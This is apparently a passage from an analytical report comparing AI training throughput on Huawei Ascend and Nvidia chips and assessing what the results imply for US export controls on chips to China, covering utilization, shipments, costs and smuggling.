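Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3 have similar numbers of active parameters (39 billion and 37 billion), so their training speeds can be compared directly, without MFU. Huawei processed about 243 tokens per second per Ascend chip, and DeepSeek processed about 1,540 per H800. At Huawei's rate, matching DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,000 Ascend chips, even if adding chips didn't slow each one down. DeepSeek had the advantage of doing much of its arithmetic in FP8.

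The next table compares large MoE runs. Figures for the 910C are per card, so they combine two dies.

| Run | Chip | Reported MFU | Delivered TFLOP/s | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend, probably 910B | 30.0% | about 57 | Huawei |
| 505-billion-parameter MoE | Ascend 910C card | 19.1% | about 135 | Huawei and Zhejiang University |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training | Ascend 910C card | 34.2% | about 242, if the peak is 353 per die | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |
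| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | 34.6%, without attention | about 342 | DeepSeek |
| Ling-1T | Nvidia Hopper | 31.4% | about 310, if the peak is 989 | Ant Group |
| Beam | Nvidia B300 | 21% | about 470 | Reflection |

The table's values for Pangu Ultra MoE, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam exclude attention, while the value for the 505-billion-parameter model includes the causal half of it. Beam's value is for steady running. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an average utilization of 18% over all executed steps, which corresponds to about 405 TFLOP/s per chip.

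Pangu Ultra MoE and Ling-1T have nearly the same MFU, but each of Ling-1T's Hopper chips did more than five times as much useful work as each of Pangu's Huawei chips. The 910C compares better. In the 505-billion-parameter run, each two-die card delivered about 40% as much throughput as DeepSeek's H800. Most of that gap comes from the card's lower utilization, because the H800's peak is only 1.4 times as high. The card delivered about 29% as much as Beam's B300, almost entirely because the B300 has a higher peak. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro result suggests that better software could bring a 910C card to more than two thirds of an H800's delivered throughput, but this estimate is less certain because it uses a peak figure from another team's logs.

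*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Nvidia's H100 with Huawei's Ascend 910, counting operations the same way on both. The team, mainly from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer ModelBest, had AI coding agents write training software for particular models and chips. For a model with about a billion parameters, the agents' software reached 50.8% MFU on two H100s and 46.4% on two Ascend 910s. At those rates, each H100 would deliver about 502 TFLOP/s. If the Ascend's peak is near 353 TFLOP/s, each Ascend would deliver about 164, or a third as much, mostly because its peak is lower.

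The agents improved on the existing software by 15.5% on Ascend but only 4.7% on the H100. This is consistent with Ascend's standard software being less mature and leaving more of the chip's speed unused. However, He and colleagues could not confirm that the Ascend baseline's own logs counted operations the same way, so the 15.5% is less reliable than the comparison between the two new programs.

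Neither test shows how well the chips work together in large numbers. For the same small model, Huawei's standard software reached 40.2% MFU on two Ascend chips in one experiment and 33.6% on 32 chips in another. Training large MoE models also involves traffic between experts and uneven loads, which don't arise with a dense model on two chips.

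## What do these results imply for export controls?

Whether training on slower chips undermines US export controls depends on the aim of the controls. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models, the most capable of their time, the controls would have failed if even one such model were trained on domestic chips, however low its MFU. If the aim is to make training more expensive, the relevant measures are cost per token and the costs that figure leaves out. If the aim is to limit the total computation available to China, the relevant measure is the number of chips multiplied by the throughput of each.

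Official texts mix these aims. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is meant to "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on US chips. An earlier BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a limit on total computation. Any shortage raises costs, whether or not that is a goal.

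### The rules in December 2026

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the bits in the number format. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, scores about 15,800 (989 TFLOP/s × 16 bits).

Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Before that, it presumed denial. The change covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. The exporter has to show that its sales to China won't delay US orders, and it can ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as to US customers. BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. In May 2026 it confirmed that the license requirement covers their foreign subsidiaries,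 according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

Few H200s reached China at first. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August, Beijing let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The US licenses were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but in November it said it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Nvidia has therefore stopped selling H200s to China, though it is still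 allowed to do so with a license.

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will supply such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, or little more than a third the size of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. Linked data centers count as one, and systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centers that already supply this much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies.

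Chinese companies could previously rent Nvidia chips abroad, so a strong Chinese model is evidence about domestic chips only if its developer has said where it trained the model.

### Have Chinese chips made the controls ineffective?

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said that companies can now train Chinese models on Chinese chips at scale, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The industry analyst Liu Dingding went further in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), saying that domestic substitution is fully viable and that Nvidia must now ease its sales restrictions or cut its prices.

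Their best evidence is LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Chi and Xu report that Meituan finished the model's full training in June 2026 on 50,000 domestic accelerators, but they don't name the chip. If each card delivered as much computing power as the Ascend 910C cards in Sun and colleagues' run, the cluster could do the work of about 20,000 H800s, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

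That same month, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. LongCat-2.0 is the strongest challenge to that statement, though it is debatable whether it is a top model. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in December, was trained on Ascend cards at every stage, but it is fairly small.

ByteDance's case is more ambiguous. In December 2026 it confirmed that it had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. The company expects the experience to prepare it for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). This suggests that ByteDance has not yet moved its largest pre-training runs to Chinese chips.

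In August 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips despite help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Huawei and several research institutions in Shenzhen later post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips, as Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026). The expensive pre-training was complete by then.

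The evidence is much stronger for inference. DeepSeek serves large numbers of users on Huawei's newer Ascend 950. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 domestic chips during a trial that processed 62 trillion tokens, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). That is a larger cluster than Meituan's, but inference needs no backward pass, and a company can split the work among independent copies of the model, so a broken chip interrupts only one copy. DeepSeek also got one attention operation to run at up to 98.5% of the Ascend 950's peak, but only while the model was reading a user's input, so this figure is weak evidence of the MFU a training run would reach.

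Liu's case for substitution rests mainly on DeepSeek's inference system, so it doesn't establish that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's in training. The title of Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) describes the split as of July. LongCat-2.0 shows that the controls have not prevented large-scale pre-training on domestic chips, but only a model on a par with the best US ones would show the same for the frontier. Chi and Xu give no MFU, cost or crash record for LongCat-2.0, so it is unclear how efficient Meituan's training was.

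### Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

Venkat Somala and Lynette Bye of the research organization Epoch AI see the number of chips as a central constraint. Huawei trails Nvidia in both performance per chip and number of chips produced. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye multiply these two gaps and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

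Better utilization cannot close a gap of that size. A 910C card would be 1.8 times as productive if its MFU rose from the 19.1% in Sun and colleagues' run to the 34.2% in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro post-training, and only about five times as productive even at 100%.

Chinese developers also report shortages. In December 2026, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Yan had an incentive to blame a shortage for the model's weaknesses, but the claim is consistent with rising demand. China's average daily token use reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times the level six months earlier, and chips that serve users are not available for training.

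If a US developer trained a model on 100,000 B300s at 470 TFLOP/s each, as in Reflection's Beam run, a Chinese developer using Huawei 910C cards at 135 TFLOP/s each would need about 348,000 of them to match that total throughput. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to data from the market research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). At that rate, it would ship about 1.14 million in the full year. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed speed of the card.

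| Basis for comparing a 910C card with a B300 | Cards needed | Share of a year's Huawei shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput in DeepSeek-V4-Pro post-training (about 242 TFLOP/s) | 194,000 | 17% |
| Throughput in the 505-billion-parameter run (about 135 TFLOP/s) | 348,000 | 30% |
| Peak speed in a 4-bit format (one seventh) | 700,000 | 61% |

The one-seventh ratio is an estimate from *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). This ratio is less relevant to training than the other two rows, because developers use 4-bit formats mainly for inference. The other two rows optimistically assume that the cards would be as fast in a cluster of hundreds of thousands as they were in much smaller ones. But Huawei's shipments are growing quickly, so the true shares for 2026 may be lower. The shipments also include chips other than the 910C.

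So Huawei could match one very large US cluster by committing about a sixth to a third of a year's shipments. If Somala and Bye's ratio is right, the same amount of computation is around 1% of Nvidia's yearly output. A US company could build several such clusters and still leave most of Nvidia's chips for other buyers.

The best reply to Somala and Bye is that China doesn't need to match total US computation to train a frontier model. Half a year of Huawei's shipments would fill 11 clusters the size of Meituan's. Developers can also get more out of the same computation. Yan said that changes to M4's design, including very sparse attention, had made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier, though that gain applies to one system and not to everything the company does. US developers can adopt similar methods.

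The ratio of 25 also compares two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Huawei supplied only 28% of the accelerators that went to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 34%, or 678,000 units. Most of these were probably weaker than the H200, because Kessler's testimony implies that few were H200s and the data don't include the B200 or B300. Comparing only these two companies therefore understates China's supply. It also understates the US supply, because Google and Amazon design their own chips.

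China's total computing capacity has grown quickly despite the controls. Chi and Xu put it at 2,592 exaFLOP/s (billion billion operations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the peak speed of about 2.6 million H100s. The figure is a theoretical maximum and doesn't show how much of the capacity is in clusters suitable for training. Chi and Xu give no US total for comparison.

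Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. McGuire (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who supports tighter controls, describes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* how Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a license and allegedly diverted some to China. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but got no clear answer. If many of them reached China, Chinese developers have had more computation than the official figures suggest, and their models are weaker evidence that they can manage with less.

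### What does cost per token leave out?

Ant Group's 20% saving does not show whether the controls raised the cost of training, because Ant compared prices inside a market that the controls had already changed. The right comparison would be with what Ant would have paid if it could have bought any chip freely, and nobody has published that figure.

Taxes alone can make one system cheaper than another, without any gain in efficiency. The US government took a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China by routing them through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If two systems cost the same per token and a tariff adds 25% to the hourly price of one, the other becomes 20% cheaper by comparison. Subsidies for domestic chips would have the same effect, with taxpayers bearing part of the cost.

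When chips are scarce, the hourly rental price can also understate what training costs a company. DeepSeek calculated that an Ascend 950 card serving users earns 118 yuan per hour at off-peak prices. In 2025, Ant listed prices of 4.50 to 27.50 yuan per hour for the chips it trained on. These figures are for different chips and dates, and DeepSeek's figure is revenue, not profit. But a company with enough customers to keep its cards busy gives up that revenue when it uses them for training, so training may cost it several times what the rental price suggests.

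It takes about 3.5 Ascend 910C cards to match a B300 at the throughputs above, so the Ascend cluster uses more electricity unless each card and its share of the cooling draw less than 29% as much power as a B300 and its share. An hourly rental price may include the cost of electricity, but a comparison of chip prices doesn't.

Cost per token leaves out engineering time, which is harder to price. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, considers it costly to move models between Chinese computing platforms because their chip designs and software are relatively closed. Cost per token also leaves out failed runs, such as the one DeepSeek reportedly had on Ascend.

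The delay caused by export controls may matter most for competition. ByteDance's Seed team estimates that leading foreign labs may use nearly 200 trillion tokens for pre-training. Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910C cards would need about 103 days at 135 TFLOP/s per card, while 100,000 B300s would need 15 days. The controls would not have stopped the training, but the developer with the B300s could train about seven such models in the same time and learn from each before starting the next.

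### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

A third view is that the controls slow China down now but push it to build an industry that could eventually make the controls pointless. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Shen that Chinese labs relying on domestic suppliers may develop more slowly than US ones, but that China is building its own entire AI supply chain, which few countries have. The Chinese technology analyst Ma Jihua said the restrictions had raised costs but also encouraged companies to coordinate their investments. Huang has long argued against giving up the Chinese market and has called doing so "a disservice to our country".

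Sales figures support this view. Huawei's shipments rose by 86% in the year to the first half of 2026, while Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44%. The chipmaker Biren's revenue rose nearly twentyfold, or possibly more, from a very low base to $183.9 million in the half-year. Software has improved too. FlagOS, an open-source system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, works with 35 chips from 21 makers, which makes it easier for developers who use it to switch from Nvidia.

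These figures don't show what would have happened without the controls. China's government wants technological independence and has restricted imports itself. BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing didn't let in the first deliveries until August and decided on them case by case. Chinese chipmakers would therefore probably have gained some protected customers even if Washington had allowed unlimited sales.

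A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment and foreign factories limit how many chips Huawei can deliver. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. McGuire expects Congress to pass a law by the end of 2026 that would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the fine patterns on chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because the controls restrict its most important ways of scaling up. By their account, extra demand would help China's chip industry more if the industry could get the equipment to meet it.
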